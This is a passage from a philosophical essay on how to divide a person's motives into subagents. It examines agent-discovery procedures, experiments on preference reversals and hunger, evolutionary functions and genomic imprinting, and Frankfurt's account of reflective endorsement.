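| First pair, bad week | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
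| Second pair, bad week | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The extra cigarettes mainly replace gum in the first pair and abstaining in the second. If the smoker's choices change to those in the last row, we can explain the change with the second pair as it is, but with the first pair only by assuming that its subagents now want different things.

The two weeks still don't determine a single decomposition, because more extreme versions of the same two subagents would fit both weeks if their weights moved less. With equal weights in the ordinary week, that week alone leaves two numbers undetermined, and adding the bad week leaves one.

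The bad week helps because we assumed it changes the weights and not the wants. Some other changes would not help. For example, if the shop runs out of gum, and each subagent divides its probability between the two remaining options in the old ratio, both pairs predict that the smoker will take a cigarette 71 per cent of the time.

### A mouse on the ice

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure for finding agents. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

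In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30.

The procedure distinguishes ordinary variables from mechanism variables. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable that determines how it depends on the others. For the choice, this is the mouse's policy; for position, it is the slipperiness of the ice; and for getting the cheese, it is the probability that the cheese is on the right.

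An experimenter fixes every variable except two, varies one of the two, and checks whether the other changes. The experimenter repeats this for every pair of variables and every setting of the rest. If the probability of cheese on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.1, a mouse that knows about the change will start going left. The mouse's policy therefore responds to the mechanism for cheese, and for similar reasons it responds to the ice.

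Two further tests separate what the mouse wants from what only helps it get that. The first makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. It would still adapt to changes in the cheese if getting cheese had no further effects, so it wants cheese for its own sake. The second test makes the mouse's choice have no effect on anything. If the mouse's policy then stops responding to the cheese, it was responding because of what the choice could achieve.

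When a policy passes both tests for some variable, the procedure labels the choice a decision and that variable a utility. It then assigns both to the same agent.

The mouse has to know about each change, usually because it has had many trials under the new conditions. Moving the cheese once, after the mouse has settled on a policy, would not test whether it adapts. The result can also depend on how much time is allowed for learning. An existing thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, so it is not an agent by this definition. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, a habit may fail the test over an afternoon, but the habit together with the learning that formed it may pass over several months.

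### A man at lunch and in the evening

Suppose a man chooses between water and wine at lunch and again in the evening. Wine harms his work a little, more at lunch than in the evening. It also makes him enjoy company more, and this effect is larger in the evening.

He might consist of two subagents, one that controls lunch and cares only about work, and another that controls the evening and cares only about company. Or he might be a single agent who cares about both work and company. The table shows his lunch drink and then his evening drink under each hypothesis.

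| What he learns | Two subagents | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Water, wine | Water, wine |
| Wine now improves his work | Wine, wine | Wine, wine |
| Wine now spoils his enjoyment of company | Water, water | Water, water |
| Evening wine will ruin the next day's work | Water, wine | Water, water |
| Lunchtime wine will make company far better | Water, wine | Wine, wine |

The first two changes each make him choose a different drink, but only the last two distinguish the hypotheses, because each gives one decision a large effect on the outcome the other subagent cares about. If he keeps drinking wine every evening even when it ruins his work, the procedure finds no link between the evening decision and work, and returns two agents. If each decision responds to both outcomes, it returns one.

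Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the right answer under five assumptions. Every agent must choose the best policy for its utility after every intervention, and must break ties in a fixed order. Only decisions may adapt for the sake of their effects. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way. The links between decisions and utilities must form a separate cluster for each agent.

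The last assumption excludes many of the inner conflicts that people describe. The first smoker's choice between a cigarette, gum and nothing is a single decision, and the procedure gives each decision to one agent. It would return one smoker with several concerns, and could never return either of the pairs in the earlier table. The procedure also merges two parts that make separate decisions but share a utility. In an example from the paper, a human and a robot both want to satisfy the human's preferences, so the procedure treats them as one agent.

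The procedure can also miss parts that bargain. Suppose a morning self wants the evening self not to drink, and goes running only because this persuades the evening self not to. If the run directly affects the evening self's utility but not the morning self's, the procedure may not recognise the morning self as an agent.

The requirement that experimenters can impose any dependence is hard to meet with a person. Even if work, company and both drinks could each take only two values, and the evening choice did not depend on the lunch choice, there would be 512 combinations of mechanisms under which to observe the lunch policy. Many of them, such as wine that improves work only if the man drinks it twice, would have to be imaginary, so the experimenter would have to rely on what he says he would do.

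Even the full set of experiments would not rule out the reversed explanation, that he wants his work to go badly and does the opposite of what he wants. Kenton and colleagues exclude it by assuming that agents optimise. Armstrong and Mindermann said that we cannot infer this kind of assumption from behaviour.

### Which variables are given

The procedure starts from a list of variables that someone has already chosen. In another example from *Discovering Agents*, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. When the list includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is a utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the readings instead makes it the utility.

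The number of agents can also depend on which variables the diagram includes. In an actor-critic system, a kind of learning program, the critic is trained to predict the reward for each possible action accurately, and the actor is trained to choose the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues find two agents when their diagram includes the predictions, but they say that a simpler diagram with one agent pursuing reward is also accurate.

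Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, explain why both can be right. They treat the single agent as a valid abstraction, meaning that the simple model faithfully captures the detailed model's causal behaviour. Neither the actor nor the critic aims at reward, but together they behave as an agent that does. Likewise, if one part of a woman only predicts how she will feel and another only follows the predictions, we could describe her as two subagents or as one agent who wants to feel well, and both descriptions could stay accurate under the same interventions.

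Jørgensen and colleagues also point out that anything counts as an agent if its utility function can give every outcome the same value, since every action is then equally good. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This rules out a rock, but a person who wants nothing and happens to react to circumstances would still qualify.

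Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent always depends on a frame of reference. The frame includes the system's boundary, the causal variables, and standards for what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether a stick in a person's hand belongs to the person. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system.

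The objection seems hasty. A passenger's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but anyone who measures it relative to the platform should get the same answer. Once two observers agree on the variables and the permitted changes, they can find out whether the man's evening drink responds to his work. But they may not agree on the variables, and Abel and colleagues say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

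### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

Psychologists have intervened on how people express their preferences. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. One was fairly safe, such as a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. People first chose one bet from each pair and later priced each bet separately.

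If the same values determine both answers, people should put a higher price on the bet they chose. The table gives the proportion of choices after which they put a higher price on the other bet.

| Experiment | People | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51% | 27% |
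| Selling prices, bets played for money | 14 | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed every time they had chosen a safe bet, and they reported preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they did not. To reduce carelessness in the third experiment, the experimenter asked each student every question three times and reminded them of their first two answers before the third. The reversals clearly persisted, though the small number of students makes the exact rate uncertain.

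One could explain this with two subagents whose goals stay constant: a cautious one that governs choices and one that loves large prizes and governs prices. The second experiment provides some evidence for this. Across its 49 pairs, people's choices depended strongly on how much each bet could lose, with a correlation of 0.82, but not on the ratio of the two prizes, which affected the prices they set instead.

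Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the same results without subagents. When people price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the bet's other features. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point. On this account, a single person uses two procedures, and that person's goals can also stay constant.

Changing from selling to buying doesn't clearly favour either explanation. On average, people asked $3.56 more than the expected value to sell a long shot in the first experiment, but offered less than the expected value to buy one in the second. The lover of large prizes would therefore have to become less influential when buying. Lichtenstein and Slovic need something extra too, since the prize is the same for a buyer and a seller. They point to earlier findings that people ask for more when they sell a bet than they will pay for it. (The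 bets also differed between the experiments, so we can't attribute the whole change to buying.)

Some people consistently prefer one bet when choosing and another when setting prices. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student had chosen a safe bet over a long shot all three times, but had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices. If we discard whatever changes between choosing and pricing, we may discard both of his preferences and have no basis for deciding which bet to give him.

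### Snacks for next week

Hunger is a more familiar intervention. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked 200 employees in Amsterdam to choose a free snack for the following week, either fruit or something unhealthy such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some people chose just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. They also knew whether they would receive the snack just after lunch or in the late afternoon. When the researchers came back, they let everyone choose again.

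The table gives the percentage of people who chose an unhealthy snack, out of 50 in each row. The last column is approximate, calculated from how many people changed their minds.

| When choosing ahead | When receiving the snack | A week ahead | On the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Sated | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Sated | 44% | 83% |
| Sated | Sated | 26% | 70% |

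People took their future hunger into account, but their present hunger also shifted their choices for the following week by about 20 percentage points. In every group, more people chose an unhealthy snack on the day than in advance.

A part that wants chocolate and a part that wants fruit could have produced these results, with hunger and immediacy both giving more weight to the chocolate part. But a single agent could also have produced the change between the two dates. Read and van Leeuwen use the β and δ formula from research on impatience. Suppose fruit gives 25 units of benefit at once and 200 later, while chocolate gives 100 at once and 100 later. With β at 0.5 and δ at 1, fruit is worth 125 and chocolate 150 to someone choosing on the day. If both are a week away, fruit is worth 112.5 and chocolate 100. The choice reverses although the benefits and β stay the same.

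This does not explain why being hungry now should affect what someone wants next week. Read and van Leeuwen attribute that effect to the difficulty of imagining a different bodily state. The people who were sated both times did not have to imagine a different state, yet many of them switched from fruit to an unhealthy snack. The researchers compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, who know how strong the desire is but expect their future selves to show self-control that they will not exercise now.

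The first question may also have affected the second answer. If only present hunger mattered on the day, the top two rows should match in the last column, and so should the bottom two. But in each pair, the group that had chosen fewer unhealthy snacks in advance also took fewer on the day. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people anchored their second choice on their first, so planning to eat fruit makes people more likely to eat it. They noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and the differences are about two people in one pair and six in the other, which could easily be chance.

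If they are right, asking someone in advance partly creates the wish for fruit that the question was supposed to reveal. Interventions on deeper concerns could have larger effects. A man who has never thought about leaving his wife may start to want to after a researcher spends an hour asking what would make him leave. Armstrong's agenda uses one-step hypothetical questions, meant to be brief enough to bring out a preference without reshaping it. But the procedure in *Discovering Agents* needs many interventions and assumes that a person's utility stays the same throughout.

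### Stable fears and changeable loyalties

The most stable part of a person may be one they would like to be rid of. A woman with a phobia of spiders avoids them at home, at work and on holiday. Neither an offer of money nor a friend's assurance that the spider is harmless persuades her to hold one. If a spider blocks the hall, she leaves by the back door, so her fear adapts its means and passes the test for an agent. Her interest in painting might disappear after one unkind review. On this criterion, the phobia is a better candidate for a subagent than the interest in painting.

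This may be the right answer for predicting what she will do. Anyone planning her holiday would be wise to treat the phobia as a fixed part of her. But it is a poor way to decide which part to help, since she might gladly give up the phobia and be sorry to lose the painting.

Similarly, a smoker's craving can survive a change of job, a new marriage and a doubling of the price of cigarettes, while his resolution to quit comes and goes for minor reasons. If we keep only the parts that persist, we will conclude that he wants to smoke and that his resolution was a passing mood.

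Loyalty has the opposite problem. A woman who helps her friend Anna move house, lends her money and keeps her secrets would stop if she learned that Anna had been stealing from her. Few people would call her loyalty unreal for that reason, and loyalty that survived every discovery might be closer to a compulsion.

We could save the loyalty by describing it differently. "She wants Anna to do well" stops being true when Anna steals, but "she wants friends who treat her decently to do well" stays true. However, we can redescribe any change of goals this way. If a man gives up his ambition when he becomes a father, we can say he always wanted success while childless and time at home afterwards. If goals may include conditions of any length, every decomposition can have constant goals, including one whose only subagent wants to do exactly what the person does in each situation. The criterion needs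 to limit how detailed these conditions can be, and a limit based on description length would bring back the problems of choosing a code.

### Which changes to allow

The verdict also depends on which interventions we allow. The table compares a man's craving for cigarettes with his loyalty to a friend.

| Change | Craving | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes double in price | Stays | Stays |
| He moves to another town | Stays | Stays |
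| The friend betrays him | Stays | Goes |
| He has six months of successful treatment | Goes | Stays |

If we allow only the first two changes, both parts are stable. Adding betrayal makes the craving look more fundamental than the loyalty, while adding treatment instead makes the loyalty look more fundamental. If we allow every possible change, including brainwashing, probably no part of anyone would be stable.

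A natural reply is that we need only consider interventions that fall within ordinary circumstances. A generalisation about people can be useful without holding in every possible condition. For the smoker, we can ask how he behaves across the prices, jobs and company that a person like him is likely to meet, and leave out what he would want after being brainwashed.

This excludes the strangest interventions, but betrayal and medical treatment are both fairly ordinary. If we weighted interventions by how often they happen, the craving might become less fundamental whenever a country improved its clinics, even though the smoker hadn't changed.

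Ordinary circumstances can also hide a part. Suppose a woman has never had money of her own and has always deferred to her husband. In the situations she is likely to meet, she shows a constant wish to please him and no wish for independence. If she inherited a house, she might move into it within a month. Restricting the test to her ordinary life would treat the effect of her poverty as a fact about her goals.

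Someone who wants to help could test only the interventions they might carry out. A friend considering hiding the smoker's cigarettes needs to know which of the smoker's goals would remain afterward, but not what he would want if he lived in a monastery. This is a sensible way to avoid unpleasant surprises. But the friend must choose which actions to consider before running the test, and if they leave out treatment, the craving will look permanent.

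## Choosing by evolutionary function

A smoker's craving looks temporary or permanent depending on which changes we test it against. Evolutionary history might let us avoid that choice, since it has already happened and we can't pick which parts of it to include. On the evolutionary criterion, a subagent is a mechanism that natural selection favoured because it pursued some end, and that end is the subagent's goal. Fear of snakes is a plausible example. If our ancestors survived more often because the fear kept them away from snakes, then avoiding snakes is its goal, even in someone who has always lived in a city without any.

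### What a mechanism is for

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) defines a thing's function by its history. Roughly, a thing has the function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and exists partly because they did. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because animals whose hearts pumped blood lived to have offspring with hearts. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) defends a similar theory based on natural selection. A fuller definition from Neander, which Buller quotes, requires the effect to have contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness, which counts the offspring they had and, with less weight, the offspring they helped their relatives to have.

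Hearts also make a thumping sound that is useful to doctors, but hearts did not spread because of the sound, so it is a by-product. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can say that something is wrong with it. As *Functions and Populations* explains, this sense of "function" allows for both side effects and malfunctions.

A model built only for prediction doesn't distinguish a function from a side effect, or a malfunction from normal working. It would include the heart's thump if that helped to forecast anything, and it would treat a failing heart as one more pattern to learn. Millikan points out that a typical mating display may well fail to attract a mate. A record of behaviour would then show that the display usually attracts no mate, even though attracting one is still its function.

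Her account also bears on which changes to allow when we test whether a goal is stable. A mouse runs from cats, but not when it is underwater or has just swallowed cyanide, and we would like to exclude such cases as abnormal. Millikan argues that normal conditions are those in which earlier mice survived because they ran, not the average conditions for living mice. If someone threw every mouse except one into outer space, the average conditions would be those of outer space, and the remaining mouse's main disposition under those conditions would be to explode.

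This criterion rejects both pairs of subagents that reproduced the smoker's choices, so it can't help us choose between them. Each pair contains a part that mainly wants cigarettes, and people have almost certainly not used cigarettes or gum for long enough for selection to build a mechanism for finding either. The smoker's craving is at most a by-product of some older mechanism, perhaps one that led his ancestors to repeat whatever felt rewarding.

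### Specialised mechanisms

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby expect the mind to contain many mechanisms with separate functions. Their main argument is that our ancestors faced many different problems, and a rule that solves one often fails at another. For example, preferring what is familiar works for choosing food, because a food you grew up eating hasn't poisoned you so far, but it works badly for choosing mates, because someone you grew up with is probably a close relative. Selection should therefore favour separate mechanisms for food and for mates.

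The psychologist Robert Kurzban uses this view to explain why people are inconsistent. If one mechanism shapes what people say about themselves and another shapes what they do, their words may not match their actions. The conspicuous donor who gives little to the poor might sincerely believe that he cares about them, because believing it makes him more convincing.

Critics reply that a specialised ability doesn't need an evolutionary history of its own. Most literate adults read without effort, and a stroke can destroy the ability to read while leaving speech largely intact. But writing is only about 5,000 years old, so natural selection can hardly have built a mechanism for reading. Defenders answer that reading reuses older mechanisms for recognising shapes and understanding speech, and that a mechanism can be specialised without being present at birth or isolated from the rest of the mind.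 This is a fair answer, but it means that we can't infer what a mechanism evolved to do from what it does well today.

A mind can have hundreds of specialised mechanisms without containing subagents in conflict. Spurrett, in *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, gives the example of temperature. Animals typically have separate receptors for heat and cold, but both serve the animal's single interest in staying within a safe range. Spurrett says much the same about habit and planning, which most theories treat as a division of labour. He thinks real conflict requires parts with incompatible preferences about what the whole should do, and some means of acting on them. Selection ordinarily gives no reason to expect such parts, since hearts, eyes and the fear of snakes all spread by helping the same animal to leave descendants.

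### Genes from the mother and genes from the father

There is an exception in which evolutionary theory does predict opposed interests inside one body. The biologist David Haig (2002), in *Genomic Imprinting*, explains it with a story about the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane, who supposedly said that he would give his life for more than two drowning brothers or more than eight drowning cousins. A gene in Haldane has one chance in two of being in a brother, so if he dies saving three brothers, one copy is lost and one and a half are saved on average. (A gene's "interest" is shorthand for whatever leaves more copies of it in later generations.)

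Haig then asks whether Haldane should die for three half-brothers who share his mother but have different fathers. Each half-brother has an even chance of carrying a gene Haldane got from his mother, but no chance of carrying one he got from his father, because they are not related on that side. The table gives the average number of copies he saves for each copy lost.

| Haldane saves | Gene from his mother | Gene from his father | Average over both |
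|---|---|---|---|
| Three full brothers | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Three half-brothers | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Five half-brothers | 2.5 | 0 | 1.25 |

The last column applies to a gene that acts the same way whichever parent it came from. Such a gene would spread if it made Haldane die to save five half-brothers, but not three. A gene that acted only when it came from his mother would spread in both cases, and one that acted only when it came from his father would spread in neither.

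A baby's demands on its mother raise the same conflict. Haig's *Troubled sleep*, a paper on night waking, starts from Robert Trivers's point that whatever a parent invests in one child reduces what is left for the others. Kotler and Haig (2018), in *The tempo of human childhood*, apply Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours a helpful act when

rB > C.

Here B is the benefit to the recipient, C is the cost to the helper, and r is the chance that the recipient carries a copy of the gene that causes the helping. When a baby helps its mother, r is 1 for a gene that is active only when inherited from the mother, 0 for one that is active only when inherited from the father, and ½ for an ordinary gene.

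Suppose a baby could wake for up to four feeds a night. The feeds would add 8, 5, 3 and 1 units to the baby's reproductive success, and each would take 4 units from its mother's. Genes from the mother do best if the baby wakes only for the two feeds worth more than 4. Genes from the father do best if it wakes for all four, and ordinary genes do best with three. This assumes that the mother's other children have different fathers. If some of them share this baby's father, his genes also do worse when she is worn out, so the difference between what is best for his genes and for hers is smaller.

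This matters only because a minority of genes act differently depending on which parent they came from. These genes carry a chemical mark, or imprint, that records the parent's sex and affects how active the gene is in the child. Counts of imprinted genes in humans range from about 120 in *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* to more than 315 in Kotler and Haig.

### The evidence from growth

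*IGF2* is a gene for a growth factor, and normally only the copy inherited from the father is active. Kotler and Haig describe a family in which some members carried a mutation that disables the gene. Those who inherited the mutation from their mothers grew normally in the womb, because that copy would have been silent anyway. Those who inherited it from their fathers grew too little, because their only active copy was disabled.

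In mice, a second gene, *Igf2r*, is active only when it comes from the mother, and its product breaks down the growth factor. Mice without an active copy of *Igf2* are small, and mice with two active copies are large. When both genes work as usual, their effects largely cancel, as we would expect from a conflict between evenly matched sides. (Primates don't imprint *Igf2r*, so people don't have this particular pair of opponents.)

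In people, too little activity of *IGF2*, or too much of the growth-restricting gene *H19*, can cause Silver–Russell syndrome, in which babies are small. The opposite errors can cause Beckwith–Wiedemann syndrome, in which babies are often large. *Mental Health, Mitochondria, and the Battle of the Sexes* notes that several imprinting disorders come in pairs like this, with nearly opposite symptoms. Imprinted genes that are active when inherited from the father tend to promote growth, and those active when inherited from the mother tend to restrain it.

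Haig also reports a cross between two species of mice. In one species, a litter often has several fathers, so selection should strongly favour paternal genes that make pups take more from the mother. In the other, one male fathers the whole litter and the female usually stays with him. Pups were larger than normal when the father came from the first species and the mother from the second, and smaller when the parents were the other way round. Paul Vrana showed that imprinted genes caused most of the difference.

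Kinship theory also predicts that imprinting should evolve commonly where embryos draw food from their mothers through a placenta. Researchers have found imprinting in marsupials but not in the egg-laying platypus, at least in the genes they examined. Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Independent origin of genomic imprinting in placental fish*, report it in a fish that evolved a placenta separately from mammals. They identified 55 protein-coding genes in the placenta that were more active when inherited from the mother and 29 that were more active when inherited from the father. One of the 55 is related to a gene that restrains placental growth in mice and humans.

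Kinship theory does not fit all the evidence perfectly. In a lizard with a placenta, earlier researchers found both copies active in the relatives of genes that mammals imprint. Zhang and colleagues call kinship theory the best supported of thirteen hypotheses about the origin of imprinting, and some rivals involve no conflict. *A Maternal–Offspring Coadaptation Theory for the Evolution of Genomic Imprinting*, for example, explains imprinting by the benefits of a good match between a mother and her offspring. But the results from the growth disorders, the mouse crosses and the fish are all in the direction that kinship theory predicts, and most evolutionary claims about the mind have far less evidence behind them.

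### Would a person recognise these parts?

Imprinted genes also affect behaviour. In Prader–Willi syndrome, the balance in one cluster of genes shifts towards the mother's genes. Babies with the syndrome cry weakly, suckle poorly and sleep a lot, so they demand less of their mothers. In Angelman syndrome, the balance shifts towards the father's genes, and babies are overactive and wake often. This pattern resembles the night-feeding example, but children with Prader–Willi syndrome overeat after weaning, and biologists still disagree about how to interpret the two syndromes.

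Haig suggests that conflict among genes might explain why people agonise over decisions, since a computer with one goal would have no reason to spend a day unable to decide. He calls this very speculative. Trivers is bolder, and Spurrett quotes him as saying that we "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self".

Spurrett accepts the genetics but doubts that it leads to separate selves. If genes from the mother favour two feeds a night and genes from the father favour four, the baby may wake for three every night. This is not ideal for either set of genes, but the baby's behaviour is consistent.

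The conflict also doesn't build separate agents in the brain. Where a single system weighs all the options, an imprinted gene can add, remove, strengthen or weaken a preference, but there is still only one system. Two genes with opposite effects on crying might waste energy by cancelling each other out, much as *Igf2* and *Igf2r* do, but the baby would have only one tendency to cry.

Spurrett allows a weaker connection. Researchers have made mouse embryos by mixing ordinary cells with cells whose genes all came from males or all from females. The cells with only paternal genes were well represented in the hypothalamus, which helps control hunger and sex, but not in the cortex. The cells with only maternal genes showed roughly the reverse pattern. Haig has speculated that this might correspond to the old division between passion and reason. If he is right, imprinted genes could shift the balance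 between two systems that exist for other reasons. Spurrett calls such systems proxies for the conflicting interests. A larger hypothalamus might benefit the father's genes, but it would not be an agent pursuing their interests.

A smoker's conflict between wanting a cigarette and wanting to stay healthy is therefore not a conflict between his maternal and paternal genes. Those genes conflict over how much to take from his mother and how far to help relatives on one side of the family, and almost every cell in his brain contains both sets. Genes that a man got from his mother also become paternal genes in his children, so a gene that restrained his own growth may be silent in his daughter. *Evolution of Genomic Imprinting with Biparental Care* (Úbeda, 2008) shows that when fathers also provide for their young, a gene's pattern of activity can even reverse as the parents' shares of the work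 change. A therapist could not talk to either set of genes as a subagent, and a friend could not choose to help one of them.

### Jealousy, generosity and childlessness

Among the motives people do recognise, jealousy and the pursuit of status do well on the evolutionary criterion, because guarding a partner or rising in a group could plausibly have left someone with more descendants. Concern for strangers may do worse. Perhaps our ancestors helped whoever was near because those people were usually relatives, or neighbours who would return the favour. Giving to famine relief abroad would then be a by-product of that tendency. Or perhaps generosity spread because it impressed onlookers, in which case its goal is to be admired. Someone who believed this and wanted to serve that goal would arrange for the giver to be praised and would not care whether the food arrived.

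Any of these histories could have produced the same giver. Biologists who study imprinting can compare species and find families with a broken gene, but comparable evidence seldom exists for a motive like generosity. The evolutionary criterion requires evidence about the distant past to settle a question about a living person, and there is often less evidence about the past than about the person. The theory itself is also disputed. In *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, Christie, Brusse and colleagues question whether functions of this kind explain the traits that have them.

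A wish to remain childless seems to fit this criterion worst of all. It is hard to see how selection could have favoured it for keeping people childless, so it looks like a malfunction or a by-product of wanting freedom or money. But Millikan's full theory also allows derived functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. If a mechanism does its job by producing intentions that people then carry out, each intention has the function of bringing about what is intended. A woman's intention to have no children would then have the function of keeping her childless, even though the mechanism behind it evolved because it helped her ancestors to reproduce.

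Selected-effects theories need something like this to account for new desires, since none of our ancestors wanted to give up cigarettes or learn to code. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that every such theory must include derived functions. But once we include them, the smoker's intention to quit and his intention to smoke both have functions. The criterion then no longer rejects his craving because it is new, but it also no longer narrows the choice of decompositions much.

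Millikan also accepts that if scattered molecules formed an exact double of the smoker by chance, the double's heart would have no function, because the double would have no ancestors. On the evolutionary criterion, it would also contain no subagents, even though it would reach for cigarettes and throw them away just as he does. Millikan compares such cases to fool's gold and notes that nothing nearly so complex has ever arisen without the right history. This reply may be good enough for a theory of biology, but it would be odd to deny that the double has an inner conflict because it has no ancestors.

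*Rethinking Functions* avoids this result by arguing that a trait's function is its regular contribution to the organism's goals, such as survival, reproduction, development and helping. The double's heart would then have a function as soon as it was pumping regularly. But it would still be hard to assign a function to a wish to remain childless, because the wish works against reproduction, which is one of those goals.

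### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it, including pellets that an experimenter throws. Where frogs evolved, most of these things were insects. Selection might have favoured the snapping because it caught food, or because it caught small dark moving things, which happened to be food. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake if its goal is food, but not if its goal is small dark moving things. Its ancestors caught food by catching small dark moving things, so knowing which frogs survived doesn't tell us which description of the goal to use. *A Proper Understanding of Millikan* lists this kind of problem among the challenges for theories that derive the content of beliefs and desires from function.

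The same problem arises with a jealous man. The goal of his jealousy might be to keep his partner or to avoid raising another man's child. For most of his ancestors, the two went together. Today a DNA test could show whether a child is his without helping him keep his partner. A friend who wants to satisfy the jealous part has to know which goal it has, but either goal would explain equally well why jealousy spread.

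We can also describe functions more or less broadly. The heart pumps, which moves blood around the body, which feeds the tissues and keeps the animal alive. Some philosophers count only the pumping as its function. If we describe a person's motives as broadly as possible, they all have the goal of leaving descendants, and the person has one subagent. If we describe them as narrowly as possible, there may be one subagent for guarding a partner at parties and another for checking the partner's phone. Selection acted on all of these effects together, so we have to choose the level of description ourselves.

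### Evolution's ends and a person's own

Some researchers hope to explain people's biases as good ways of using limited thinking time in the environments where humans evolved. If this worked, we would know something about the planner, which would make a person's wants easier to infer from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann reply in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this approach seems extremely difficult in practice and assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case".

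A person's goals can differ from the evolutionary functions of their desires. A couple using contraception may want sex without children, although the desire for sex presumably spread because it led to children. If we treated that function as the couple's goal, we would have to count their use of contraception as a mistake, and a machine meant to help them might sabotage it.

A defender can reply that the criterion only identifies a person's parts and gives them no authority. We can say that jealousy is a single mechanism with a function, and that it responds wrongly when it is triggered by a partner's long-lost brother, without thinking that anyone should act on it. Knowing that a taste for sugar evolved when sugar was scarce may even help someone ignore it. Whether to act on a part would then depend on something else, such as whether the person approves of it.

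This seems the best way to use evolutionary function, but it gives up the hope of using function to decide which part a friend should help. It can still leave out parts that matter. In the woman torn between her novel and her daughter, the wish to care for her daughter has an obvious evolutionary history, while novels are only a few centuries old. Her friends would not dismiss her wish to write as a side effect rather than a real part of her.

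## Choosing by the person's own reflective endorsement

On the criterion of reflective endorsement, the right decomposition is the one the person approves after careful thought. We could ask the woman who is torn between her novel and her daughter. If she thinks it over and says she cares deeply about both, that seems a better reason to count both wishes as hers than anything that happened to her ancestors.

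A person can endorse a description of his parts, or he can endorse one of the parts. A smoker may agree that one part of him craves cigarettes and another plans for his future. This is a claim about how he works, and he could be wrong about it, as he could be wrong about why his back hurts. He may also say that the planning part speaks for him and the craving part doesn't, which is more like taking a side than reporting a fact. He could accept the description without taking a side, or be determined to quit without knowing what parts he has.

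We need the person's approval of the description to choose a decomposition, but we need to know which part he sides with before deciding which part to help.

### Frankfurt's addicts

The best-known account of taking sides among one's own desires is in a 1971 essay by Harry Frankfurt, which Watson (1982) reprints in the collection *Free Will*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his patients, but who doesn't want to take it. Frankfurt calls a second-order desire a second-order volition if the person also wants the first-order desire to move them to act.

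Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same irresistible addiction.

| Addict | What he wants to win | Which desire speaks for him |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | The desire to refrain | The desire to refrain |
| Willing | The desire for the drug | The desire for the drug |
| Wanton | He doesn't care | Neither |

The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants the second desire to win, which makes it more truly his own, so he can say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The wanton may have the same two desires, but he has no preference about which one moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to restore the craving if it faded.

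All three addicts take the drug whenever the craving comes, so a record of their drug use wouldn't distinguish them. A fuller record might, since the unwilling addict tries everything he can think of to stop. A friend who accepts Frankfurt's account would support the unwilling addict's wish to refrain, even though he always ends up taking the drug. The criteria based on prediction and stability would give more weight to the craving.

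The account doesn't cover wantons, and Frankfurt counts all very young children among them. A mother whose two-year-old both wants and doesn't want to get into the bath still has to decide which wish to go along with.

It also doesn't show which desire to change when first- and second-order desires disagree. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes could stop wanting them, or stop minding that he does. *It's Easy Being Free* argues that revising the second-order volition may even be more rational, since that volition is arguably more responsive to reasons. If a friend only wanted the smoker's desires to agree, persuading him to enjoy his habit would work as well as helping him quit, and would probably be easier.

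### Watson's objection and two replies

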